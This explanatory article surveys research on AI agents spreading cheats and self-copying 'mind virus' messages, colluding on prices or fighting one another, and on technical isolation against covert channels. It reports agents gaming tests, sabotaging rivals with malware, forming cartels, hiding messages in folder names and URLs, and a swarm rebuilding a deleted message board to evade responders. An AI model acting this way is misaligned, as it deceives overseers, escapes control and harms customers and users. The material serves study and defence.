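The networks are weaker evidence of spread from a single source than they appear. Only six agents could see the planted cheat, about 3% of those that were free to choose, so most of the first 11% to cheat must have had another reason. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. Seeing honest teammates fail was apparently enough to make some agents look for a way around the test.

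The shape of the network seemed to matter less. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

#### What the simple model leaves out

In the earlier experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 76% of unwarned agents cheated. Multiplying that rate by six neighbours predicts 4.6 new cheaters per existing cheater, but in the networks the number of cheaters grew only about 1.4 times per round. One reason is that agents share neighbours, so a second cheater often reaches agents that the first has already reached. The problems probably also differed in difficulty, and the copying rate rises with the number of cheats an agent sees.

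Hu and colleagues add something important that the simple model lacks, which is competition from honest work. In their model, agents learn from a pool of code that has passed the tests. Each agent sees k examples from the pool. It copies with probability θ if exactly one of them is a cheat, and it passes honestly with probability u if none is. While cheats are still rare, their share of the pool changes in each round by a factor of

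R = kθ / u

Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks, because fewer honest solutions are mixed in with the cheats. With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 if agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, and about 1.7 if they can solve only 30%. Cheating would therefore die out on the easier tasks and spread on the harder ones, even with the same agents and the same willingness to cheat. This fits the OpenAI incident, where the agents on the message board had mostly been given impossible tasks.

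The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. When agents worked on the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally replaced the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents made it more common as they passed code along, and the comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive. A fixed copying rate can't represent a cheat that agents become more likely to copy as it spreads.

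Reviewers can bring R below 1 by keeping cheats out of the pool. But even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were also more lenient when they knew the code had passed the tests.

The number of agents may affect how behaviour spreads in ways that a single copying rate doesn't capture. Research described by City St George's, a university in London, found that a group of agents can behave in qualitatively different ways as it grows, so a test at one size may not apply to another. The agents had a deliberately simple coordination task, and the bias measured was the gap between what individual agents preferred and what the group settled on, which is not necessarily harmful.

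### Messages built to spread

Attackers can also spread bad behaviour between agents deliberately. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that the attacker can instruct an agent to copy the hidden text into its messages to other agents, so that it spreads like a computer virus. Another 2024 attack spread through specially altered images. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the effects last longest when an attack reaches the agents' memory.

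#### Mind viruses

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that spread by persuasion. They started with messages promoting a cause and had a language model rewrite them over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. The causes ranged from mild ones, such as the welfare of whales, to hostile ones, such as the supremacy of AI over humans.

In one setting, six agents worked together on a software project, and one had instructions to convert the others. The AI supremacy message converted Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Some Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and wrote programs to copy the message into every file they could find. The whale message also converted Haiku agents, which began planning software to translate whale calls.

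The second setting tested whether an idea could spread along a long chain of agents that had never met. Agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages, and then lost all memory except for their files. These included a file of personal instructions that each agent read at startup and could edit. Agents that had written the idea into this file converted the next agent 55% of the time, which by the 1/p rule is enough for the idea to spread if each agent meets two others. Agents that had saved it elsewhere succeeded only 17% of the time, and usually failed because they never brought it up. Preventing agents from editing their instruction files is therefore an obvious safeguard.

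Ideas also changed as agents retold them. After several meetings, a message about the dominance of American technology had become a note that the agents depended on a particular kind of processor and operating system. The versions that lasted best included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word. Some carried harmful actions, including one that deleted files from a user's home directory.

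When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning of "mind viruses" to the agents' instructions, the agents became almost completely immune. Attempts to evolve a message that could get past the warning failed. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the message. Having a task also protected agents, mostly because it distracted them from passing the message on. The researchers then built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the messages failed to spread by persuasion. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but no sign that any had been very successful.

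Warnings worked much better against self-copying messages than against accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. One likely reason is that an instruction to copy a message looks strange once an agent knows what to look for, whereas a teammate's approved code looks like normal work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally refused even without a warning, and objected to the self-copying itself.

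#### Signals without a visible meaning

A warning can only help if the agent has something to recognise. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied signals whose meaning is hidden. Language models form odd associations during training. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, a fondness for the number 613 makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents in a chain to love such a number and spread its preference along the chain. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the associated animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total, and then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

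The preference for lions weakened along the chain but did not disappear. On average across ten numbers linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did after a conversation about random numbers, and the sixth agent about twice as often. For most of the ten animals in the study, however, the sixth agent's difference from this baseline was no longer statistically significant.

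To see whether this could do harm, Weckbecker and colleagues looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the average gap in scores between the two kinds of number was one percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. Discussing numbers of either kind lowered the score more, from 78.7% without any such conversation to about 74% for the third agent. When the researchers presented the work at the ICML machine learning conference, they replaced "viral misalignment" in the subtitle of *Thought Virus* with "spreading subliminal biases", which describes these results better.

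Anderson notes that the risks Papadopoulos and colleagues found are currently easy to mitigate, while hidden associations would be much harder to filter or monitor. He also suspects that ideas that would catch on among agents are hard to invent in a laboratory, in which case the defence against mind viruses may have worked mainly because the viruses tested were weak.

A filter that looks for mentions of lions would find nothing in these conversations, but one that looks for anything unusual might well flag several agents praising the number 613. A stronger version of the attack would need a signal that is common in ordinary work, such as a choice of variable names, and Weckbecker and colleagues did not test one. The associations between numbers and animals also differ from model to model, so an agent built on another model might repeat the number without coming to prefer lions, though it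 could still pass the number on to an agent that would.

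## Do AI systems that share an environment collude or fight?

Agents that influence one another may cooperate or fight. On OpenAI's message board, agents gave useful discoveries to strangers. About two weeks before the reports on the message board, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents sharing a machine locked one another out and wrote malware to sabotage one another's work.

The same agent can collude or fight, depending partly on its goal. OpenAI's agents were trying to beat a test, and one agent's success didn't hurt the others. Agents told to rewrite the same program in different languages can't all succeed. Sellers in the same market fall in between, because they compete for customers but all earn more if prices stay high. Agents' behaviour also depends on the information they have about one another. An agent whose work keeps disappearing may treat its neighbour as an attacker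 when the neighbour is only following different instructions. Training may also have rewarded an agent for helping other agents or for beating them.

Cooperation between AI systems can be good or bad, depending on how it affects other people. When two coding agents stop fighting, their users usually benefit, but when agents running two rival shops stop competing, customers pay more. An agent that had only learned to get along with other agents would cooperate in both cases.

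### Three agents rewriting one program

In each run of Anthropic's experiment, three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to translate a Python program on a shared machine, each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model.

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would leave it alone. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against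 an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

The researchers counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

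Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their malware and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had hidden from the others.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs, Mythos agents won by force and only later restored the other agents' access. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at carrying out its plans isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner.

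Some of the truces were also questionable. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The fighting stopped only because the agents decided among themselves something their users should have decided, which comes close to collusion. The 98% includes these truces as well as those in which the agents stop and ask a person, which don't raise this concern.

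All three agents in a run used the same model, so a Mythos 5 agent that proposed a truce was dealing with two others that were likely to accept. Testing mixed groups would show whether a conciliatory agent can calm an aggressive one or just gets locked out. Repeating the experiment with agents that know about one another from the start would show how much of the fighting came from misunderstanding.

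### Explicit and tacit collusion

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree on prices, and tacitly when they keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's prices without any agreement. Competition law treats the two very differently. Explicit agreements are easier for a monitor to find because they leave messages behind.

Anthropic tested whether AI agents would collude or fight in a simple market with three to eight sellers. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When they could see only public listings, they still matched one another's prices to the penny.

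Matching prices alone are weak evidence of tacit collusion, because sellers with the same costs should also end up at the same price if they compete hard. That price would be close to wholesale, so the size of the markup matters more, but Anthropic doesn't give it for the market without a private channel. The explicit agreements are clearer evidence, because the agents wrote down what they were trying to do.

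Economic theory explains why sellers with the same selfish goal may either collude or fight. Suppose n sellers could earn a total profit of π per round at a high price, and share it equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole π for one round, but the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything again. If δ is the probability that there will be another round, keeping to the high price is worth π / (n(1 − δ)) on average. This is at least as good as undercutting when

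δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Collusion can last if the chance of another round is at least 67% with three sellers, or at least 87.5% with eight. These thresholds don't depend on whether the sellers can talk, so high prices can in principle survive without messages. Messages mainly help the sellers agree on a price and reassure one another that they will stick to it.

Agents sometimes fail to sustain cooperation that would benefit them all. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does so. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total rewards. The similarity that helps agents arrive at the same price can also lead them all to break an agreement at once.

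### Cartels in Vending Bench Arena

Vending Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, is a longer and messier test of the same behaviour. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, according to TechFeed, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and transfer money. The agents know their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are, because they use human pseudonyms.

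Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also behaved dishonestly in Vending Bench. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

Most of the dishonesty went away, but profits also fell. In the single-player version of the test, the final balance dropped from $10,937 to $2,992 at the maximum effort setting and from $7,971 to $5,787 at the setting below. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

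Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Anderson therefore goes too far in writing that the bad behaviours, which included illegal cartels, disappeared once the hostile-agent training was gone. That training can't be the only source of collusion. A model with some knowledge of economics and instructions to maximise profit may suggest a minimum price without any special training. Removing the training was also not a controlled experiment, since Opus 4.8 probably differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways too.

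The improvement didn't last in a later Claude model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a customer dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. If Fable 5 received such training, the training didn't prevent collusion.

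In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both colluded and fought in a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several price schemes, then broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products.

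A model that makes more deals has more to break, so the count of broken truces doesn't establish that Opus 5 was the least trustworthy of the three. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Vending Times credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure comes from the single-player test.

On the day of that Arena round, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. Both results can be true, because a model may behave well across a wide range of test conversations and still give in to a year of commercial pressure from rivals. Opus 5 may also have treated the Arena as a game in which a cartel hurts nobody. Opus 4.8, at least, could easily tell Anthropic's fully simulated audit sessions from real use. Vending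 Bench therefore shows that these models know how to form cartels and will do so in a simulation, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with real customers.

### Collusion inside a team

Agents in a market have a reason to collude because their operators want profit. Even in a team with a shared goal, two members might work together at the others' expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure this. The agents divided up software jobs, arranged hospital transfers or scheduled meetings. They discussed their plans over several rounds before each made its choices.

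The tasks were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best score each agent could have achieved if the others' choices had stayed the same. An agent's regret is the difference between that score and its actual score. If an agent scored 7 but could have scored 10, its regret is 3. To see whether a pair of agents had benefited at the others' expense, the researchers subtracted the pair's average regret from the average regret of everyone else. A higher result means the pair did better relative to the rest of the team. GPT-5.4 also read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

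In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. In one version the pair had ordinary instructions, and in the other the researchers told them to maximise their own joint score. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed in each way.

| Change from a team without a secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
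|---|---|---|
| The pair gained relative to the others | 11 | 15 |
| The collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel, even if nobody asks them to. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this because it includes any gain, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were as likely to go up as down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about 32% of the time. At least 15 would go up only about 1% of the time, so the evidence that the instructions have an effect is much stronger. Some models may still collude unprompted, but this count doesn't show which ones.

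The content of the secret messages also matters. In an example with ordinary instructions, one agent told the other which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. This is good teamwork and could easily improve the pair's results without hurting anyone. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. Giving the pair an extra channel that the whole team could read would help separate the two.

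The experiment is more informative about monitoring. Agents often planned to collude but then made choices that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the collusion scores for messages had only a weak, slightly negative correlation with what the pair gained. A monitor that reads only messages could therefore flag agents that discuss collusion without acting on it and miss others that benefit without discussing it.

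An agent's role affected how much damage it could do. In the hospital task, some groups of agents had instructions to sabotage the whole team. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources raised the team's regret from its normal range of 0.04 to 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.30. Groups of ordinary department agents generally did less damage because they had fewer options.

In the software task, the researchers had colluders try different ways of persuading the rest of the team. Presenting a bad choice as helpful advice worked most consistently. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired because the colluders all went for the task that suited them best and got in one another's way. In the worst cases, their own regret rose to more than two and a half times its previous level. Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records before anyone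 acted on them both significantly reduced collusion.

The tasks were short, most teams were built on a single model, and the auditors knew from the start which agents might be colluding. An operator watching a thousand agents would first have to work out which ones to suspect.

### Do swarms become more ambitious?

So far these agents have colluded over fairly limited aims, such as a higher price or an easier task. Anderson argues that unsanctioned swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and will therefore be more dangerous. He bases this loosely on a post by Hu and Mallen about how swarms could contribute to an AI takeover. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

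#### Formation

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than it has, so it has more reason than other agents to recruit help. Suppose 1% of agents have ambitious goals, and half of these agents try to recruit others, while only 1% of the remaining agents do. Ambitious agents would then make up about a third of recruiters, despite being only 1% of all agents.

The result depends on how often agents with modest goals get stuck. If 20% of them try to recruit, only about 2.5% of recruiters are ambitious. The OpenAI incident looks much more like this second case, because most of the agents on the board were stuck on a test. Anderson expects the balance to shift as agents improve, because they will get stuck less often on ordinary work. But greater skill doesn't help with an impossible task, so operators who keep assigning such tasks by mistake will keep producing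 swarms with modest goals.

#### Drift

A swarm's goal might also become more ambitious over time. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals may spread further because they give agents more reason to seek influence. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and the evidence so far is against it. The OpenAI swarm's methods became more extreme, but even when it broke into another company's servers, it was still only trying to find out how to pass its test.

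The experiments on mind viruses also give drift little support, since Claude Haiku agents adopted the whale message but not the one about AI supremacy. Agents that hold an ambitious idea may have more reason to spread it, but others also have more reason to reject it. Anderson accepts that nobody yet knows whether ambitious goals spread better after accounting for how hard agents try to spread them.

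#### Selection

If operators shut swarms down, the ones that survive are likely to be the most persistent and the best hidden. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company cleared the first one. He also says OpenAI had not detected the first board, but OpenAI's account, published the same day as his essay, says responders had seen it.

Selection can only happen if something passes from one swarm to the next. Little passed directly from the first board to the second, since OpenAI had deleted the first board's messages. Training is a more plausible route, because the model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board was running. Anderson worries that later models will read about such incidents or learn from agents that took part in them. He expects this effect to be small unless the incidents keep happening.

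The weakest step in the argument is from persistence to ambition. A swarm that pursued only test answers could be very persistent and very well hidden. Ambition may even make a swarm easier to catch, because seeking more resources means accessing more systems, and someone may be monitoring each one.

Formation is the strongest of the three reasons, and it depends on some agents already having ambitious goals. The OpenAI incident gives little support to the claim that swarms become more ambitious, but it shows that swarms can do serious harm without ambition.

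### What should training reward?

Developers increasingly train agents to work with others, and Anderson argues that each way of doing so has its own hazard. Agents that earn rewards for teamwork may become too willing to drop their own task for one a group gives them. OpenAI believes its collaboration training contributed to the message boards in this way. Limits on message length could also lead agents to use a shorthand that people can't read.

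Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team creates other problems. An agent can take credit for another agent's work, do less than its share, or make its own work hard to follow so that no one else can build on it. If agents compete directly, they may learn to exploit one another. Training an agent to resist exploitation may also make it keep pursuing its current goal when a person wants it to stop.

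Anderson argues that adding an AI grader to penalise collusion or cheating doesn't solve the problem. As long as either leads to a higher reward, training favours agents that do it more subtly, and some may learn to collude with the grader.

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from Anthropic's experience with Vending Bench. Training a model to stand up to hostile agents contributed to its dishonesty, and removing that training left its successor easy to cheat. The evidence about teamwork is weaker, though Mythos 5 is a suggestive case. It nearly always made peace in the programming experiment, but in the British government's tests a Mythos 5 agent left public messages inviting other agents to work with it. Both behaviors could come from the same readiness to treat other agents as partners, although two observations can't establish that. A developer could test this by training copies of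 one model with different rewards, then putting each copy through both the programming conflict and the pricing game.

Some behaviour would be right in both tests. An agent that finds another agent undoing its work can stop and ask its user what to do, and an agent that receives an offer to fix prices can refuse and report it. Developers could reward this behaviour directly, without making agents more cooperative or more competitive in general. But it only works if someone responds to the questions and reports. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard business target and no effective way to raise a problem may learn that complaints change nothing. Stopping to ask also makes agents less useful, since companies use them largely to avoid supervising every step.

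## How are AI systems kept apart technically?

Technical isolation is meant to stop messages, such as an offer to fix prices, from reaching an agent. Unlike training, it can therefore work on agents that would accept the offer. But two agents with no obvious connection may still share a disk, a processor or a package server, so an operator first needs to define precisely what counts as keeping them apart.

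### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference, a concept researchers still build on. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The users can be people, programs or AI agents.

To test whether agent A interferes with agent B, take any sequence of actions by everyone on the machine and record what B sees at the end. Then delete A's actions, run the rest again from the same starting point, and compare. If w is the full sequence and w∖A is the sequence without A's actions, A does not interfere with B when

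what B sees after w = what B sees after w∖A, for every possible w

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) calls the deletion "purging". If purging ever changes what B sees, A has a way to affect B, even if neither agent has discovered it. The definition covers influence in only one direction, so isolating two agents from each other requires meeting it in both directions.

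This is a strict standard. Suppose nothing A does to a certain file may affect B, and the file doesn't exist yet. Goguen and Meseguer point out that even after A creates the file, the machine must still respond to B as if it didn't exist. Hiding the contents would not be enough, because names can carry messages too. OpenAI's agents later put messages in the names of folders on the package server, and any agent that could list the folders could read them without opening anything.

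Noninterference, unlike corrigibility, still holds when agents work together. If neither A nor C can affect B, they can't affect B jointly, because deleting both agents' actions is the same as deleting A's and then C's, and neither deletion changes what B sees. An operator can therefore check possible senders one at a time.

The guarantee covers only the system in the mathematical model. Goguen and Meseguer left out secrets that users work out from information they are allowed to have, as well as anything users learn by other means. For example, two perfectly isolated agents could still have read the same web page.

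### Covert channels

Agents that share a computer compete for its hardware, so real systems only approximate noninterference. When A runs a heavy calculation, B's work may take longer. If B can measure time, deleting A's actions would change what B sees. A designer can prove the system secure using a model of it that leaves out time, but B could still detect A's activity from the delays.

Lampson's 1973 paper on confinement had already described such covert channels. Lampson noted that two programs can communicate through any effect one has on the machine, however small, by encoding the message so that it survives noise. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

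Lampson's less demanding remedy, limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data, protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one bit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, which stops an agent from opening files in other containers by ordinary means. But all the containers on a computer use the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

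A product called gVisor adds a barrier by intercepting the requests that a container sends to the kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare that uses gVisor to limit the damage when an attacker tricks an agent into running malicious commands. Even then, the agent shouldn't be able to read other containers' files or take control of the host, the computer that runs them all. But researchers have found vulnerabilities in gVisor's networking code.

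A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to reach the host, an agent has to break out of the program that imitates the hardware. A simpler program has fewer flaws to find. Firecracker, which cloud companies use for short jobs, imitates only a few devices and starts in a few hundred milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox of this kind for coding agents, argues that putting the host's kernel out of reach makes the design stronger than a container, though its security also depends on how well it is built. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports that current models with strong hacking skills escape sandboxes in tests often enough that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain them.

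Many sandboxes rely on a supervisor, a program that applies the operator's rules and keeps the logs. An agent that takes over the machine the supervisor runs on can switch off the rules and rewrite the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine and uses processor features to separate the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent can reach the outside only through a file system and a message connection, both run by the supervisor, so even an agent with full control of its own operating system would have to go through the supervisor for every file and connection.

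The design still depends on the supervisor's machine and the computer's built-in software having no flaws the agent can exploit. It also leaves some covert channels open. For example, the agent could time its hardware requests to send signals to a host that an attacker controlled. Airlock is a prototype, and Abdollahi and colleagues measured its speed on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware.

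AI systems on separate computers don't compete for a processor and memory, but the computers usually still share a network, a storage system or an administrator's account. An air gap also removes the network, but people can still carry data between the computers. If a technician updates both computers from the same writable drive, an agent on one could leave a file on the drive for an agent on the other.

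### Network limits and credentials

Most agents need an outside connection to work, so operators usually let them connect only to a list of approved destinations. This stops an agent from contacting arbitrary servers, but any approved destination may pass its messages on to others.

Agents that can read but not write can still send messages, because a request to read can contain one. OpenAI gives a made-up example based on behaviour it found in training. An agent requests a web address that includes its name, its answer to question 12 and a plea for the answer to question 19. If the service lists recently requested addresses on a page, every other agent can read the message there. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on another agent sandbox, argues for rules that cover the type of web request and the exact page, so that an operator could approve only part of a site.

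Combinations of permitted services are harder to anticipate. During the July incident, one agent got a public screenshot service to load a page containing a small program. The program fetched data from elsewhere and displayed it on the page, and the agent read the data from the screenshot.

Giving each agent its own credentials limits what a single leak exposes. It also lets investigators tell which agent did what, provided the records identify individual instances and not only models. Tracekit Box and Airlock go further and keep credentials out of the agent's reach. A program outside the sandbox adds the credentials to requests the rules allow. The agent never has the credentials, so it can't post them on a message board, but it can still misuse any request the rules allow.

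Giving agents separate credentials doesn't keep them apart if they can all write to the same place. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential on July 6, and two days later agents were leaving messages for one another again.

### Why shared services matter most

About 1,200 agents used the second message board at OpenAI. The number of possible pairs among them is

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

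A system of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible direct connections between pairs. An operator could block all of them, and the agents could still reach each other through one shared store that they can all write to. This takes only 1,200 connections, one for each agent, and all of them may look legitimate. The store also keeps messages, so the sender and the reader don't have to run at the same time.

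Even without a shared store, an operator has to block almost every direct connection between agents to keep them apart. If the operator blocks 99.8% of the pairs and misses the rest at random, the remaining 1,439 links would still typically join nearly 90% of the agents into a single group, in which a message could reach any agent if those in between passed it on. But if a shared store is the only connection, removing it separates all the agents at once.

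Noninterference is a test for services that agents can't do without. A package server passes if it gives every agent the same read-only set of packages, because then nothing one agent does changes what another receives. OpenAI's server failed this test because it accepted files and folder names from agents.

A server that accepts nothing from agents may still let them communicate if it has a cache, which keeps copies of recently requested items so that repeat requests are faster. One agent can send a 1 by requesting an obscure package and a 0 by not requesting it, and another can read the signal by timing its own request for that package. The operator can close this channel by filling the cache in advance and then freezing it, but agents can then get only the packages that someone predicted they would need.

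Memory shared by several agents is harder to replace with a fixed copy, because the agents use it to pass information to each other. Operators mostly protect it with filters and access rules. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that such defences give no formal guarantee about what leaks as information passes from agent to agent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a research survey, recommends keeping material from users, tools and other agents distinguishable, and planning for recovery after an attack has reached memory. An operator with no record of where each entry came from may have to erase the whole memory to be sure of removing one planted instruction.

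### Context leakage

A model works from the text in its context window, which includes its instructions and the conversation so far. If one agent handles requests from several people in the same window, it may reveal one person's information to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this context leakage and attributes it partly to training, since most models learn to talk with one user at a time. In one study it cites, models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising meetings between several parties, even though their prompts included explicit privacy instructions.

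Agents on the same team can also leak data to each other. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) studied teams in which a coordinator gives work to other agents. Messages between agents leaked private data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that auditing only the outputs would miss 41.7% of violations, but that is roughly the difference between the two rates. If both rates refer to the same set of cases, at least 60% of the cases with a leaking message had no leak in the final output, so the audit would miss more than they say. A leak inside a team may do less harm than one to an outsider, but it can put the data into logs and memories that other people use.

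The most direct remedy is to use a separate context window for each task and each person. Operators can also give an agent only data it is allowed to share. A third method replaces sensitive data with placeholders. For example, an agent arranging a delivery would write "send the parcel to ADDRESS_7" without seeing the address. A trusted program would then check that the agent is allowed to use the address before filling it in.

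An agent can also write a program to process data instead of reading the data directly. Special software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send it to a forbidden destination.

Separate windows can protect an agent against hidden instructions as well. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. One has tools but never sees untrusted text, such as a stranger's email. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so a malicious instruction in the email can't make it send anything. However, it also can't look anything up. The paper proposes letting that model use tools under rules that become stricter once it has read something untrusted.

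### Messages and delegation

Most teams of agents need to communicate, so the operator tries to confine their communication to channels it has chosen. Rushby studied this problem as "channel control". His main example is an encryption machine that takes in readable messages and sends out coded ones. The body of each message must go through the machine's encryption device, while the address bypasses the device so that the network can read it. No information may pass between the two sides by any other route. A similar rule for AI agents might be that agent A can affect agent B only through a reviewer. Even if the operator proves that every message passes through the reviewer, the reviewer may still fail to recognise a bad one.

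Messages are easier to review when they have a fixed form. An agent that sorts insurance claims, for example, could send the next agent a claim number, a date and an amount instead of a paragraph. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such forms mainly because they prevent misunderstandings, and a program can check that every field is complete. They also leave less room for hidden messages. A form with four fields and 16 options for each carries at most 16 bits, while a paragraph of 500 lower-case letters can carry more than 100 times as much. This benefit shrinks if the form includes a field for comments or attached documents.

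Agents can also get around a barrier by delegating. An agent that isn't allowed to delete records can ask one that is, and the second agent may assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

The usual defence is to narrow permissions at each step and check them again immediately before each sensitive action. If an agent with access to all customer records delegates one complaint, the subagent should get access only to that customer's records. Sandlock applies this idea to a chain of programs and makes the kernel enforce the limits at each stage, so they don't depend on a model's judgement. Operators also need to ensure that shutting down an agent shuts down its subagents, which might otherwise keep working unnoticed.

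### Layers of defence

Since every barrier can fail, operators combine several. If two layers each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers, such as an administrator's password that opens both. That cause alone accounts for a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The chance that both layers fail is then roughly

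0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 900. A third layer with the same weakness barely helps.

| Layers | Independent failures | A tenth of failures defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

With 1,200 agents each making one attempt, the chance that at least one gets through two layers is about 11% if the failures are independent and 73% if a tenth of them share a cause. A software flaw, however, is either present or absent, and once one agent finds it, every agent in contact with that agent can use it. Both figures leave this out because they are calculated as if break-ins were a matter of luck.

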